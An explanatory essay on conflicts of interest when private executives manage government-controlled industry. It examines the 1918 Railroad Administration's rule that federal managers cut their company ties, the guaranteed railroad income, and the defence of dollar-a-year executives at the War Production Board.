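# Conflicts of interest when private executives manage government-controlled industry

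## What a conflict of interest is when the state controls an industry

An official has a conflict of interest when a private stake or duty could interfere with the public duty of the post, whether or not it does. Such conflicts are nearly unavoidable when a government takes control of an industry. The government needs people who can run railroads, steel mills or aircraft plants, usually quickly, and most of those people work for the companies concerned, own part of them, or expect to go back to them. The United States faced this problem on a large scale in both world wars, and would face it again if it took over a laboratory that develops the most advanced AI systems, which it has not done.

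Excluding such executives would remove the conflict, but also much of the competence. When President Kennedy asked Congress to rewrite the federal conflict rules in 1961, he wrote that high standards "must not impair the ability of the Government to recruit personnel" of the best quality. But if executives serve on their own terms, the public must trust decisions made by people who may answer to someone else.

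### Four ties to a company

Stock ownership is the simplest tie between an official and a company. An official who owns stock in a steel company grows richer when a government order brings that company more business, even if nobody at the company asks for anything.

A company that keeps paying a vice-president who has left for Washington has leverage over that person because it can stop the salary. In a 1960 report, the New York City bar association described this arrangement as "two payrolls and two paymasters". It objected that the outside payer can cut off part of the official's income, that the official may favor the payer even without pressure, and that colleagues who see the arrangement become suspicious and bitter.

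Expecting to return to a firm creates a conflict of interest even if the firm pays nothing. An engineer who hopes to rejoin an aircraft maker in two years has a reason not to harm it now, and there may be no written record of that hope.

Habits of mind can also create a conflict. A manager who has spent thirty years on one railroad may sincerely believe that its methods are best, and may choose them for the whole country even when no money is at stake. This belongs to the wider class of conflicts of loyalty, in which allegiance to a firm, its people or its mission can influence decisions, as well as money.

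The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court case *Crandon v. United States* (1990) illustrate what it can take to undo these ties. Five executives left Boeing, the aircraft maker, for government posts in 1981 and 1982 and severed all financial connection with the company. One of them, who became an assistant secretary of the Navy, estimated that leaving cost him about $825,000, including some $77,000 in stock options and $250,000 in retirement benefits. Boeing paid him $183,000 to reduce the loss, and paid the five a total of $485,000. None of them promised to return to Boeing or received a promise of reemployment. Once in office, none took part in a procurement decision that affected Boeing.

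The government sued anyway, arguing that the payments had created a conflict of interest. It lost because the statute covered only payments to people already in government, and Boeing had paid the five before they became federal employees. The justices acknowledged that a generous parting payment could make an official more inclined to favor a former employer. To calculate the lost salary, Boeing assumed that each person would serve until the end of the presidential term or until age 65, whichever came sooner. The company thus treated public service as temporary, though it did not promise anyone a job afterwards.

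### What each remedy reaches

Resignation means giving up one's posts in the company. It ends the salary and may forfeit benefits that the company has promised but not yet made final, as the Boeing executives found. The official keeps any shares they already own and can return to the company later unless another rule forbids it.

Divestiture, which is selling or giving up a conflicting financial interest, deals with shares. An official who has resigned and divested has no income from the company or stake in its profits, but still has the expectation of returning to it and the habits of mind formed there.

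Recusal means staying out of a particular decision in which one has an interest. It leaves the official's outside tie in place but can prevent it from influencing decisions where it would do harm. A Justice Department opinion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's collection dealt with an incoming official who meant to keep an affiliation with a private employer. The department saw no immediate conflict with the duties of the post, but added that its standards of conduct might require the official to stand aside from any matter affecting that employer. Recusal works well when such matters arise only occasionally, but badly when the official is in charge of an entire industry. An official who divides the nation's steel among its users cannot avoid every decision that affects a particular firm, because any steel given to one firm leaves less for the others.

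Disclosure means telling the government, and sometimes the public, about an interest. It covers shares, salaries and any written agreement to return to a company. An unspoken hope of going back is much harder to disclose. Disclosure leaves the tie in place and relies on other people to watch the official. Congress has decided that this is not enough for some ties. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that, under the ban on outside pay at issue in the Boeing case, neither good faith nor full disclosure excuses a forbidden payment.

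A waiver is written permission for an official to take part in a decision despite having a financial interest in it. It does less than any other remedy to reduce that interest. Whoever signs a waiver has judged that the official's help is worth the risk or that the interest is too small to matter, and the waiver is justified only if that judgment is sound.

None of the remedies on this list changes how an executive thinks. An executive who sells their stock still has the outlook that came with the experience that made them worth recruiting. The most a government can do is appoint people from other backgrounds to work alongside the executive, or have someone outside the industry check the decisions.

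### Operating companies and directing an industry

People speak of executives "running" an industry for the government when they may mean either of two quite different jobs.

One job is to run companies under federal control, which means that the government possesses and directs them but private owners still own them. The Railroad Administration held the country's railroads this way from 1918 to 1920. Its federal managers, who had to give up their company posts under a severance rule, ran the railroads' operations, including crews, timetables and repair shops. The danger is that a manager who expects the owners to get their railroad back, and hopes to work for them again, could spend public money on its track or send it traffic that would more sensibly go over a rival's line.

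The other job is to direct companies that remain in private hands. The government does this by awarding contracts, setting priorities for which orders suppliers must fill first, and allocating scarce materials. In the Second World War, the War Production Board and the agencies before it did this work, and many of the dollar-a-year men served in them. President Roosevelt set up the board in January 1942. Without having to take over companies, it told factories to convert to war work, rationed steel, aluminum and rubber, and stopped the manufacture of goods such as refrigerators and nylons.

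Directing may be the worse source of conflicts, though it can look more innocent because nobody has lost any property. The companies still compete and keep their profits, so almost every order makes some of them better off than others. In 1942, for instance, the board restricted the use of copper in new sound and projection equipment for cinemas, but let manufacturers deliver the machines they had already built. The exemption was sensible, but it suited a manufacturer with a full warehouse better than one with an empty one, and an official from either firm would have known that.

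An official can also benefit their own company without favoring it over its rivals. Delaying the shutdown of civilian production makes money for every company in the industry, including the official's own, and may look like ordinary caution to outsiders. Officials who direct an industry also see figures on competitors' output, stocks and plans, and an executive who later returns to their company will still know that information.

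An official has a conflict of interest when their decisions can make a company richer or poorer while they still have a tie to it, whether or not the government has seized anything.

### Why the salary was one dollar

A dollar-a-year man was an executive who worked for the government for a nominal salary of one dollar a year, usually while his company kept paying him. The practice is older than the First World War, but the war made it common. Merchants, manufacturers and bankers joined government departments whose work they knew. They took only the token salary and necessary expenses, according to the reference entry *Dollar-a-Year Man*. About a thousand people served on these terms during the war.

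The usual explanation for the dollar, that federal law did not let people work for the government for nothing, is nearly right. To protect the budget, the law forbids agencies to accept "voluntary services", since a volunteer might later send in a bill for more than Congress had provided. But the law has never banned all free work. In 1913 the Attorney General distinguished voluntary service from gratuitous service, which a person has agreed in advance to do without pay.

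The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, still relied on that distinction in *Department of the Treasury* (2014). The case concerned four people who had worked unpaid at the Treasury in 2010 and 2011, three of whom had written daily briefings on European financial markets. GAO decided that the Treasury had broken the law because none of the four had signed a statement beforehand that they expected no pay and gave up any claim to it. The same work would not have broken the rule on volunteers if all four had signed.

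The holder of a post cannot waive a salary fixed by statute. If no statute fixes the salary, the agency may set it as low as zero, a rule that GAO's manual of appropriations law traces to the same 1913 opinion. The Justice Department similarly concluded that certain White House posts for which Congress had set no minimum could carry nominal pay or none. By 1917, then, the dollar salary was probably more a convenience than a legal necessity. It made the executive an employee on a definite salary and avoided later disputes about pay.

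All of this concerns what the government might owe the official. Who else may pay the official is a separate question, though the two have sometimes overlapped. In 1905 a meat-packing firm offered to pay the salaries of Agriculture Department employees who would inspect its pork before export. The Comptroller of the Treasury refused the offer under the rule against voluntary services. GAO notes that later rulings relied instead on a rule against adding private money to an agency's funds.

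### The 1917 ban on outside pay

On March 3, 1917, a month before the United States entered the First World War, Congress directly addressed the question of government employees who were also paid by private bodies. Its concern was the federal Bureau of Education, not industry. The bureau had been paying some of its staff one dollar a year while the Rockefeller Foundation, universities and other private bodies paid their real salaries. Senator Chamberlain of Oregon thought some of these bodies "inimical to the education of the youth of this country" and proposed to forbid the bureau to use their money.

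The clause that passed went much further. Although it was still part of the bureau's appropriations, it barred all government officials and employees from receiving "any salary in connection with his services" from any source other than the United States, except state, county and municipal treasuries. It also forbade any person, association or corporation to "make any contribution to, or in any way supplement the salary of" an official for government work. The Attorney General justified the rule in 1922 on the ground that no official "should serve two masters" to the prejudice of unbiased devotion to the country, wording repeated in the Justice Department's *Applicability of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Acceptance by FBI Employees* (1997).

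Read literally, the clause described the dollar-a-year men quite precisely, weeks before they arrived in large numbers. But companies kept paying most of the executives they lent. The words "in connection with" left some room for this, because a company could argue that it was paying an absent vice-president for his standing in the firm, as it always had, and not for his work in Washington. The bar association's 1960 report gives the obvious reply that if a company pays someone who now works full time for the government, and is not paying for past services, people will assume it is getting something current for its money.

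Critics complained for decades that the phrase was too vague. In 1962 Congress replaced it with "as compensation for" and exempted officials who serve without compensation, known as WOCs. The ban is now section 209 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The federal ethics guide *Supplementation of Salary* gives the standard example of a highly paid executive who joins the government and may not let her old company make up the difference in pay. If she took no government salary, section 209 would not stop the company from paying her in full.

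The United States has tried four ways of handling such conflicts of interest. The government can make executives give up their company posts before they manage anything for it, as the Railroad Administration did in 1918. It can bring them in while their companies keep paying them, arguing that it could not otherwise get them, or not in time. It can leave company officers in their jobs and place them under government authority. Or it can let officials keep some of their ties, provided that they disclose them, stay out of certain decisions or obtain a waiver.

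## Cutting all ties: the Railroad Administration's rule of 1918

President Wilson took over the country's railroads by a proclamation of December 26, 1917, and made William G. McAdoo, his Treasury secretary, Director General of Railroads. McAdoo did not write the severance rule until later. The proclamation, which appears in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), allowed him to work "through the boards of directors, receivers, officers, and employees" of the companies for as long as he chose. Until he ordered otherwise, they would keep running the trains in the companies' names. In his first general order, McAdoo kept everyone in place, reporting to the same superiors on the same terms, and put national needs before "any actual or supposed corporate advantage".

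McAdoo depended on these people and, according to Financial History (2024), understood that the government could not direct more than two million railroad workers on its own. But the previous nine months had given him reason to worry about executives who tried to serve both the nation and their own companies. In April 1917 the railroads had promised to merge their competitive activities for the war and had accepted the orders of a committee of railroad executives, the Railroads' War Board. Frank Haigh Dixon, in *Railroads and Government* (1922), praised the board's handling of troops and supplies but found that each executive still dealt with his own customers and kept the business that normally came to his line. The board did not order the railroads to pool all their facilities until November 24, after freight had jammed the eastern lines.

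Dixon blamed the law as well as the executives. Railroads could not legally pool their earnings, so a company that gave up traffic to a less crowded rival got nothing in return. An executive who held on to his traffic was protecting his stockholders from that loss. A government could address this conflict by guaranteeing the companies' income, so that losing traffic cost them nothing for the time being, or by separating the managers from the companies, and in 1918 the United States did both.

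### The presidents stay, January to May 1918

On January 18 McAdoo divided the railroads into three regions and put a sitting railroad president in charge of each: A. H. Smith of the New York Central in the East, C. H. Markham of the Illinois Central in the South and R. H. Aishton of the Chicago & North Western in the West. In a letter of February 4 he told them to treat all the railroads as one system and not to hold back from a change that served the public because a particular railroad would lose traffic. He also warned them that the public would still regard railroad managers as "imbued with the attitude of private management", however disinterested they were. He kept for himself any decision that substantially affected the public, such as a large cut in passenger service.

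The eastern appointment soon caused trouble, because Smith now gave orders to his own company's great rival, the Pennsylvania Railroad. *PRR Chronology 1918* (2004), a day-by-day history of the Pennsylvania, reports that he chose his subordinates mainly from the New York Central and joined McAdoo in diverting western traffic from the Pennsylvania to the Central. The Central's best-known train, the Twentieth Century Limited, kept running, while the Pennsylvania had to cut back the competing Broadway Limited. Pennsylvania officers deeply resented these changes.

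McAdoo (1918), in *Report to the President*, explained that through traffic between Chicago and the East was diverted to the more northerly lines because Pittsburgh, on the Pennsylvania's route, had suffered some of the worst blockades in American railroad history. The decision may well have been right, but the man carrying it out was still president of the railroad that gained from it, so he could not easily convince those who lost by it.

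Smith and the Pennsylvania also quarreled over how superintendents should work, a matter in which nobody had an obvious financial stake. In March he accused the company's superintendents of spending too little time on the line and relying too much on written reports. Samuel Rea, the Pennsylvania's president, replied angrily that some of these men controlled as much mileage and tonnage as the general managers of smaller railroads. The *PRR Chronology 1918* attributes the dispute partly to a difference in organization. A New York Central superintendent mostly supervised train movements, while a Pennsylvania superintendent had much wider duties. Smith seems to have judged the Pennsylvania by the habits of his own company, a tendency that resigning from the New York Central would not have changed.

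Meanwhile McAdoo tried to control the companies' officers by order. On January 28 he forbade them to spend operating revenue on lobbyists, elections or lawyers who were not doing necessary legal work. On March 28 he made each company's president its principal authority in operating matters, under McAdoo's own authority, and told the chairmen of the boards to keep out of those matters. A few days later, about seven weeks before he separated the managers from the companies, he ordered every railroad to open a separate set of "Federal books" for business done under federal control.

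### The removals

The *PRR Chronology 1918* records how McAdoo ended officials' ties to the railroads, starting at the top. On March 10 he announced that all his own staff had resigned their posts with individual railroads. Three days later Robert S. Lovett resigned as a director of the New York Central. McAdoo had just put Lovett, a former chairman of the Union Pacific, in charge of decisions on railroad improvements. On April 1 the Railroad Administration decided that everyone at regional level and above should work for it alone.

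On May 20, Walker D. Hines, McAdoo's assistant director general, summoned Rea and Daniel Willard, the president of the Baltimore & Ohio, to Washington and told them that no company president would have any part in operating the railroads for the government. Rea protested that the existing managements had worked the railroads well beyond their capacity of 1916 or 1917. The news surprised most of the other presidents.

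McAdoo's order was a public announcement dated May 21, which the United States Railroad Administration printed separately from its numbered general orders. He wrote that he would place a federal manager in charge of each railroad, starting in the East and extending the policy elsewhere as convenient. He put the change into effect gradually, although a newspaper report headed *Rail Presidents Removed* said he had relieved every railroad president in the country of active duty in a single day. The federal managers would answer to the regional directors, and the companies' boards would no longer have authority over operations. Both regional directors and federal managers had to "sever their official relations with the particular companies" and become "exclusive representatives" of the Railroad Administration.

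McAdoo promised to choose the federal managers, as far as practicable, from each railroad's own operating officers, who knew its employees and its condition. He could also choose its president. Ralph Peters resigned as president of the Long Island Rail Road in June and became its federal manager. Elisha Lee, acting vice president in charge of operations on the Pennsylvania's eastern lines, became their federal manager, and George L. Peck, another vice president, took over the western lines. To a large extent the same people kept running the railroads, but they now took orders only from the government.

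The reorganization also met part of the Pennsylvania's complaint. McAdoo moved the railroad's eastern lines into a new region under Markham, who, unlike Smith, had never competed with the Pennsylvania. Markham had also resigned from the Illinois Central and his other companies. Smith kept the western lines. The New York Central did not elect his successor as president until June 1, and the *PRR Chronology 1918* describes him as "loaned" to the government, which suggests that the New York Central hoped to have him back.

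Some people speculated that McAdoo was punishing Rea for leading the railroads' campaign for higher freight rates. In his memoirs, McAdoo accused several presidents, including Julius Kruttschnitt of the Southern Pacific, of insubordination and of sabotaging his efforts. Such anger may well have affected the timing of the rule, but it does not fully explain it. McAdoo had already made his own staff resign their railroad posts in March, and the rule removed helpful presidents along with difficult ones. Willard lost his operating role on the same day as Rea, although McAdoo had built the Railroad Administration on an organizational plan Willard had drawn up in 1917.

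### McAdoo's case for severance

McAdoo set out his reasons in September 1918, quoting the Gospel that "no man can serve two masters". He argued that the purpose of federal control was to run the railroads efficiently for the war and for the public, while a company president was properly concerned with the interests of his company. To avoid "all ambiguity of obligation", he thought it wise to release the presidents from operating duties and give the work to managers with "a direct and undivided responsibility and allegiance" to the Railroad Administration.

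The argument for the rule holds even if everyone is honest, and the rule protects the owners as well as the public. McAdoo pointed out that company officers were now free to defend their stockholders and creditors. They needed to in the summer of 1918, because the government and the railroads were still negotiating the contract that would settle how much the companies received and how well the government had to maintain their property. Most of the railroad executives who met in New York on July 12 to consider a draft objected to it. A company president who was also the government's operating manager would have been bargaining for good maintenance for the owners while deciding how much maintenance the government would provide.

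Cutting ties also makes it easier for managers to obey orders that hurt the company they came from. An officer or director owes a duty to the company, and sending its freight over a rival's tracks is hard to reconcile with that duty. A manager who has resigned from the company no longer faces that conflict. This is perhaps the best practical argument for the rule, since the purpose of federal control was to use the railroads without regard to who owned them.

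McAdoo's case for the rule is stronger on bargaining and public trust than on moving freight. According to the *PRR Chronology 1918*, the backlog of freight cars in the congested eastern territory fell from about 200,000 in January to 70,000 by the middle of March, while the presidents were still running their railroads. The end of an exceptionally severe winter must have helped, so the figures do not prove that the presidents served the government well. But they show that the worst of the blockade could clear without the presidents cutting ties with their companies, once someone in Washington could overrule those companies.

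### What the rule left in place

The rule covered posts in the railroad corporations. McAdoo wrote that regional directors, federal managers and general managers had to sever any relations with the corporations "as either officers or directors". In the May announcement he wrote of "official relations". He did not mention shares, pensions or promises of re-employment in either statement, so the rule as worded let a federal manager keep his railroad stock.

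The Railroad Administration sought to preserve pensions. In April 1918, when McAdoo told the regional directors to close the offices through which railroads competed for freight and passengers, he promised to protect the railroad insurance and pension rights of long-serving employees who had to move to other work. That promise covered agents and clerks, so it is little direct evidence about federal managers. But in September he was still only considering a uniform pension plan for railroad employees, so a manager with many years on one line probably still expected his pension to come from that company.

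McAdoo wanted his managers to believe that they had a future in the industry. He announced the new system partly to reassure officers that their railroad careers "will not be narrowed, but, if anything, will be broadened". He also promised to preserve each railroad's identity. By law, federal control could last no more than 21 months after the formal conclusion of peace. Financial History dates the return of the railroads to March 1, 1920, after 26 months of federal control. A federal manager appointed in the summer of 1918 knew that his railroad's owners would probably have it back within a few years and might then choose its officers.

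McAdoo's list of officials who had to cut their ties did not include advisers, some of whom influenced the Railroad Administration's decisions. In March 1918 he approved a plan under which the purchasing agents or purchasing vice presidents of three leading railroads would come to Washington to advise on buying supplies. The railroads' purchases then came to between $1 billion and $2 billion a year. A second committee, of three men experienced in finance, would advise without pay.

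Two appointments announced five days apart in July 1918 show how unevenly the Railroad Administration dealt with ties outside the large railroads. It chose Charles N. Rambo to manage its insurance section and announced that he would resign from his position at the Mutual Fire, Marine & Inland Insurance Company, which the railroads had set up for their own insurance. When McAdoo made M. J. Sanders federal manager of the Mississippi and Warrior waterways, the administration listed his business connections as qualifications. Sanders had managed a steamship line's Gulf ports for 30 years. He was also a director of a small railroad and of the Lake Borgne Canal Company, and Lake Borgne lay on one of the routes his new barge service would take to New Orleans. The announcement included nothing about his giving up any of these ties. The severance rule, as McAdoo later worded it, would have required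 him to leave the railroad's board but not the canal company's.

McAdoo had divided duties of his own. He remained Treasury secretary, so he had to raise money for the war while finding capital for the railroads. Wilson considered this an advantage because one person could keep the two kinds of borrowing from interfering with each other. McAdoo also had political ambitions, which a rule about company posts could not address. The Railroad Administration restricted political activity by railroad officials and employees, but *Don't You Hear all the Railroad Men Squeak?* (2014), a historical study of his campaign for the 1924 Democratic presidential nomination, concludes that he used federal control to build a constituency for himself.

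### The guaranteed income

The arrangement also compensated the owners. In the Federal Control Act, which Wilson signed on March 21, 1918, the U.S. Congress (1918) authorized him to guarantee each railroad a yearly payment of up to its average annual "railway operating income" for the three years ending June 30, 1917. Dixon explains that this meant operating revenue minus operating expenses and taxes, adjusted for the rents that railroads paid one another for equipment and shared facilities. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, calculated the average, and the parties to a contract had to accept its figure. Anything the railroad earned above the guarantee belonged to the United States.

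Suppose a railroad had operating income of $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in the three years. Its guarantee would be at most:

(8 + 10 + 12) ÷ 3 = $10 million a year

If federal operation earned $12 million, the company would receive up to $10 million and the government would keep the other $2 million. If it earned only $7 million, the company would still receive up to $10 million, and the government would have to make up the $3 million difference. Congress provided a fund of $500 million for such shortfalls and other costs of federal control.

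New investment could raise the payment. If the government ordered the same railroad to build a $1 million freight yard, it could lend the company the money and charge the cost to the company. The company would then receive an additional return on that cost at a rate set by the President. At 6 percent, the guarantee would rise by $60,000 a year. The President could also agree to a different payment if a railroad's three years had been so abnormal that the average was plainly unfair. The government could pay a railroad without a contract up to 90 percent of the estimated amount, or $9 million in this example.

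The guarantee removed much of the conflict that had undermined voluntary cooperation in 1917. A federal manager who still owned stock in his old railroad could not increase its guaranteed payment by sending it more freight, and a company that lost traffic to a rival lost no income while federal control lasted. The government took over the risk of a bad year. In the first four months of 1918, the railroads' net operating income was $131 million lower than in the same months of 1917, according to the *PRR Chronology 1918*.

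### What a company could still gain or lose

The owners still cared about the condition of their property because they would get it back. Congress required each contract to provide for the return of the railroad "in substantially as good repair" and with substantially as complete equipment as before. Routine maintenance came out of operating expenses, so a manager who hoped to work for the owners again had a reason to spend generously on it. If the manager of the railroad in the example spent an extra $500,000 on maintaining the track, its operating income would fall from $12 million to $11.5 million. The government would keep $1.5 million instead of $2 million, while the company would still receive its $10 million and would later get back a better railroad.

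Congress allowed the government to recover the cost of repairs and improvements that it should not fairly have to bear, and told the parties to take account of what each railroad had spent on maintenance in the three years before. McAdoo added limits on improvements, which, unlike routine repairs, were charged to the company. At first, those costing more than $25,000 needed his approval. From January 1919, a regional director had to approve any improvement costing $1,000 or more, and officials in Washington had to approve any costing more than $10,000, except in emergencies and some urgent cases.

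A manager could also err in the other direction and neglect the property to make federal operation look cheaper. The owners accused the government of something like this. After the railroads returned to private control, Kruttschnitt denied before a Senate committee McAdoo's claim that the government had returned them in as good condition as it had found them, according to the newspaper report *Senators Hear S. P. Executive*. Both men had a stake in the matter, since Kruttschnitt was chairman of a railroad company and McAdoo was defending his own record.

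Wartime routing could also affect a railroad's future traffic, because a shipper who had become used to a rival's line might stay with it. The railroads could not easily compete for these shippers, because McAdoo had stopped them from soliciting business and had closed many of the offices that did it. The Pennsylvania's Broadway Limited never regained its prewar standing against the Twentieth Century Limited. A yearly payment based on past income could not make up for losses of this kind.

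The same rivalry obstructed permanent improvements. In December 1918, seven months after removing the presidents, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control for five years, partly because he could not build efficient shared terminals while the railroads held to their "selfish and irreconcilable competitive interests". He expected the companies to sue when federal control ended if the government built without their consent, and he thought much of the public's investment might be lost. Severance had removed the companies' interests from the operating offices, but the companies could still defend them in negotiations and, if necessary, in court.

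Finally, the railroads had a stake in the outcome of federal control. According to 1914-1918-online's *McAdoo, William Gibbs*, railroad managements feared that McAdoo might prove government ownership could succeed. A federal manager who wanted a career in private railroading had some reason to share that fear, and railroad workers suspected managers of wanting federal control to fail. This conflict would be very hard to detect, because bad luck can produce the same results as half-hearted management.

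### Pay under federal control

A rule that executives cut ties with their companies works only if the government can replace enough of the salary they lose. McAdoo paid his managers well by government standards, but railroad officers had earned as much as $100,000 a year under private control. The seven regional directors earned between $40,000 and $50,000, and nobody in the Railroad Administration, including the federal managers who ranked below them, earned more. McAdoo took no salary as Director General.

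He acknowledged that many officials were now earning substantially less than before, but he refused to cut salaries further. Looking beyond the war, he reasoned that younger railroad officers had to see that promotion was still worth working for, or the industry would stop attracting able people.

McAdoo also claimed a saving in the number of officers, but his report overstated it. He wrote that the railroads had employed 2,325 officers on salaries of $5,000 or more under private control, and that 1,925 were doing the same work for the government, a reduction of 400. His own table shows that the 1,925 were only the officers on the individual railroads. Another 136 worked in the regional offices and the central administration. The correct total was therefore 2,061, and the reduction was 264, or about 11 percent instead of 17 percent.

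The salary figures do include those 136 people. Total pay fell from $21,320,187 to $16,705,298 a year, a saving of about $4.6 million. With the corrected count, the average salary fell from about $9,170 to about $8,105, or roughly 12 percent. Some of the government's saving became a cost to the companies. Officers who chose to stay with their companies no longer counted as an operating expense, and McAdoo moved the general counsel of various railroads from the operating payroll to the companies' payrolls. The Pennsylvania alone kept about 189 corporate employees during federal control.

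All this was easier for McAdoo because the Federal Control Act let him run the railroads on their own revenue, without a separate appropriation from Congress. He could pay his regional directors and federal managers from freight charges and passenger fares. An agency that directed companies without operating them would have no such income, so it would have to ask Congress for the money or find executives who did not need a government salary.

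## Keeping executives on company pay: the defence of the dollar-a-year men

Unlike the Railroad Administration, the agencies that directed private industry in the two world wars had no revenue of their own to pay executives, so they often let companies keep paying the people they lent. Donald Nelson, who ran American war production from January 1942, defended this arrangement before a critical Senate committee. The United States had tried a looser version in 1917, and Congress had intervened within months.

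### Industry committees and the Lever Act

In 1916 Congress created the Council of National Defense, six cabinet secretaries advised by a commission of outside experts. It was set up to plan industrial mobilization but had no power to direct it, and many of its ablest men served only part time, according to a research guide from the reference publisher EBSCO. When the United States entered the war, the council had to try to coordinate Army and Navy purchases. Its advisory commission set up a Munitions Standard Board, then replaced it with a General Munitions Board.

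The quickest source of advice was the trades themselves. The council formed committees of leading producers, who told the government how much of a material their industry could supply and on what terms. Elbert Gary, the chairman of U.S. Steel, headed the steel committee, and John D. Ryan, the president of the Anaconda copper company, headed the copper committee. These committees were effectively on both sides of the sale, since copper producers, for example, advised the Army on what to pay them for copper.

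The government sometimes benefited from this arrangement. In March 1917 Ryan and other producers sold the Army and Navy about 45 million pounds of copper at roughly half the market price. But officials could not easily tell a generous offer from a self-serving one without asking someone else in the copper business. The War Industries Board took over much of the work in July 1917. Michael Martorelli, writing in the magazine Financial History, says it had dozens of subcommittees "largely headed by businessmen seeking to protect their own interests".

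Congress responded in August 1917 with a section of the Lever Act, a law mainly about food and fuel. It covered anyone acting for the United States, including unpaid volunteers and advisers. Such a person could not urge the government to place an order with a company in which he had a financial interest. He could not recommend the order, or let his committee recommend it, without first disclosing the interest in writing, and he could not take part in awarding it. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $10,000, five years in prison, or both.

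Suppose a shoe manufacturer sat on a committee that advised the Army on boots. Under the Lever Act, he could tell the Army how many pairs the industry could make by the spring, but he could not lobby for his own factory or take part in the award if it was bidding. The Act did not stop his company from paying him, because it restricted what an official could decide. Congress had dealt with officials' outside pay separately, in a ban it passed in March 1917.

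The producers' committees could not easily continue under this rule, and most had disbanded by the end of the year. Industries then worked through the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to form "war service committees" that openly represented the sellers. The War Industries Board built up its own commodity sections to represent the government. Businessmen from the trade still ran many of these sections, often for a dollar a year, but they no longer also represented the sellers.

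In March 1918 President Wilson made the financier Bernard Baruch chairman of the board and widened his powers. Martorelli judges that mobilization was finally becoming efficient by June. It is hard to know how much the separation of buyers from sellers contributed, because Baruch's new authority and a year's experience came at about the same time. The improvement also came late. Gropman (1996) notes in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that American forces fought the war largely with French and British munitions.

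### The scheme in 1941 and 1942

President Roosevelt set up the Office of Production Management (OPM) in January 1941 under William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors. Like the War Industries Board, it relied on branches for particular materials and industries, and it staffed many of them with executives from those industries. By the start of 1942, several hundred people were serving there for a dollar a year or without compensation (WOCs).

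On January 13, 1942, Roosevelt announced that Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, would head a new War Production Board (WPB) with "final" authority over procurement and production. A newspaper editorial that month, archived by Utah Digital Newspapers, supposed that a report critical of OPM had forced the president to act. The report came from Senator Harry S. Truman's committee investigating the defense program.

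According to the official 1946 history of the wartime agencies, Nelson held all the President's powers over industry, raw materials, factories, priorities and rationing, and the board around him only gave advice. Yet he changed little below the top. He took over OPM's staff, including its dollar-a-year men, because he feared losing momentum if he brought in new people and built a new organization.

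Nelson had good reason to worry about delay. When the United States declared war, about 15 percent of its industrial production was going to the military. Roosevelt wanted 60,000 aircraft, 45,000 tanks and 20,000 antiaircraft guns in 1942 alone. Nelson concluded that the country could meet those targets only by converting many civilian plants, and he gave himself six months to do it. In peacetime, a government can spend a year recruiting salaried experts for a new agency, but Nelson would have had to replace several hundred people in the middle of the conversion. The risk of delay is perhaps the best argument for keeping the men he had, although it does not show that OPM should have hired them on company pay in the first place.

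The scheme had some safeguards. Nelson's stated policy was to borrow an executive only when no equally qualified person would take the job at a government salary, and the government investigated candidates before appointing them. Executives who remained on company pay were also supposed to stay out of decisions that directly affected their companies.

That last rule resembled the Lever Act, and its usefulness depended on the word "directly". It plainly covered a request for more aluminum from the executive's own company, but it was less clear whether it covered an order to a whole industry. In February 1942, for example, the board required makers of many kinds of brushes to mix at least 45 percent of other materials with their hog bristles. An official from a brush company could help write that order without making a decision that named his employer.

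Nelson also kept the borrowed executives away from contracts. Roosevelt's order allowed him to take over the Army's and Navy's buying, and many people urged him to. He told the Truman Committee that he had not considered it "for 5 minutes". He said that the kind of men he wanted could not have come to Washington and held the contracting power without exposing themselves to "great criticism". He also thought that moving the work would slow production. The armed services therefore continued to choose suppliers and sign contracts.

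This was probably a stronger safeguard than the rule about an executive's own company. It removed the easiest way to reward an employer, and nobody had to work out which decisions were "direct". But it left the branches with considerable power over materials. The board put chromium under complete allocation in the same month, and a company could not fill an Army contract for stainless steel parts without chromium.

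### Nelson's case from knowledge

Nelson appeared before the committee on January 28, 1942, about two weeks after his appointment. Time welcomed the clash as "a real fight, out in the open", and noted that the men he was defending took the government's symbolic dollar while "still drawing industry's thousands". A press caption from that day, the Truman Library's *Donald M. Nelson and Senator Harry S. Truman* (1942), summarizes his central argument that he had to have these men because their knowledge of business was essential.

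The work of the industry branches supports him. *Victory* (1942), the Office for Emergency Management's weekly bulletin, reported in February that the board's iron and steel branch had told steelmakers to persuade users of plate to adopt designs that strip mills could supply. The war effort badly needed wide steel plates, which only a limited number of mills, the sheared plate mills, could roll. Strip mills made a different product but had spare capacity, so moving customers to them would free the sheared plate mills for war orders. Whoever gave that instruction had to know what each kind of mill could produce and which customers could redesign their goods.

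Some of the knowledge concerned mundane details. The board ordered hosiery makers to pack twice as many women's stockings in each box and to leave out the individual wrappers, and expected to save 7 million pounds of boxboard a year. It had already banned brass eyelets in shoes, which saved enough brass for a million shell cases. An able economist could have found such savings eventually, but someone with years in the trade would probably find them sooner.

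The branches also had to get companies to cooperate. When military demand for goatskin and kidskin rose, the board asked the leather industry to devise new methods and find substitutes. It could ration the skins, but it depended on the industry for new ideas. A respected figure from the trade may get a better response to such a request than a career official would. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was blunter about how to enlist industry. In a remark that Gropman quotes, he said that in a capitalist country preparing for war, "you've got to let business make money out of the process".

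The need for expertise is a good reason to hire executives but a weaker reason to leave them on company pay, because a steel executive who resigns from his company still knows how a strip mill works. In 1918, many of the Railroad Administration's federal managers cut their company ties and continued to run the same railroads. The need for expertise justifies company pay only if the executives would not have come on other terms.

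Defenders can also point to results. The WPB directed the production of $185 billion worth of armaments and supplies, according to EBSCO. Gropman reports that by late 1943 and early 1944 the United States was making almost as many munitions as its allies and enemies combined. But he warns against treating this as a miracle. The country had abundant raw materials, good transport, a large skilled workforce and two oceans to keep bombers away from its factories. At the end of 1941 it also had five million unemployed people it could put to work. He thinks a better-run mobilization could have produced more munitions sooner.

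The change from OPM to the WPB also complicates the argument from results. Knudsen shared the direction of OPM with the labor leader Sidney Hillman, which made it what the official history calls a "weak and bifurcated organization". At the WPB, Nelson had undivided authority and largely the same staff. If production went better under him, the borrowed executives can hardly have been the main obstacle before, but their presence cannot explain the improvement either.

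### Testing the salary argument

Nelson also defended the arrangement by pointing out that government salaries were far below what these executives earned in business. In January 1942 a senator from Oregon proposed a new federal division to increase mineral output. Its director would earn $10,000 a year, according to the Roseburg News-Review (1942), an Oregon newspaper. A member of Congress earned the same, and a cabinet secretary earned $15,000.

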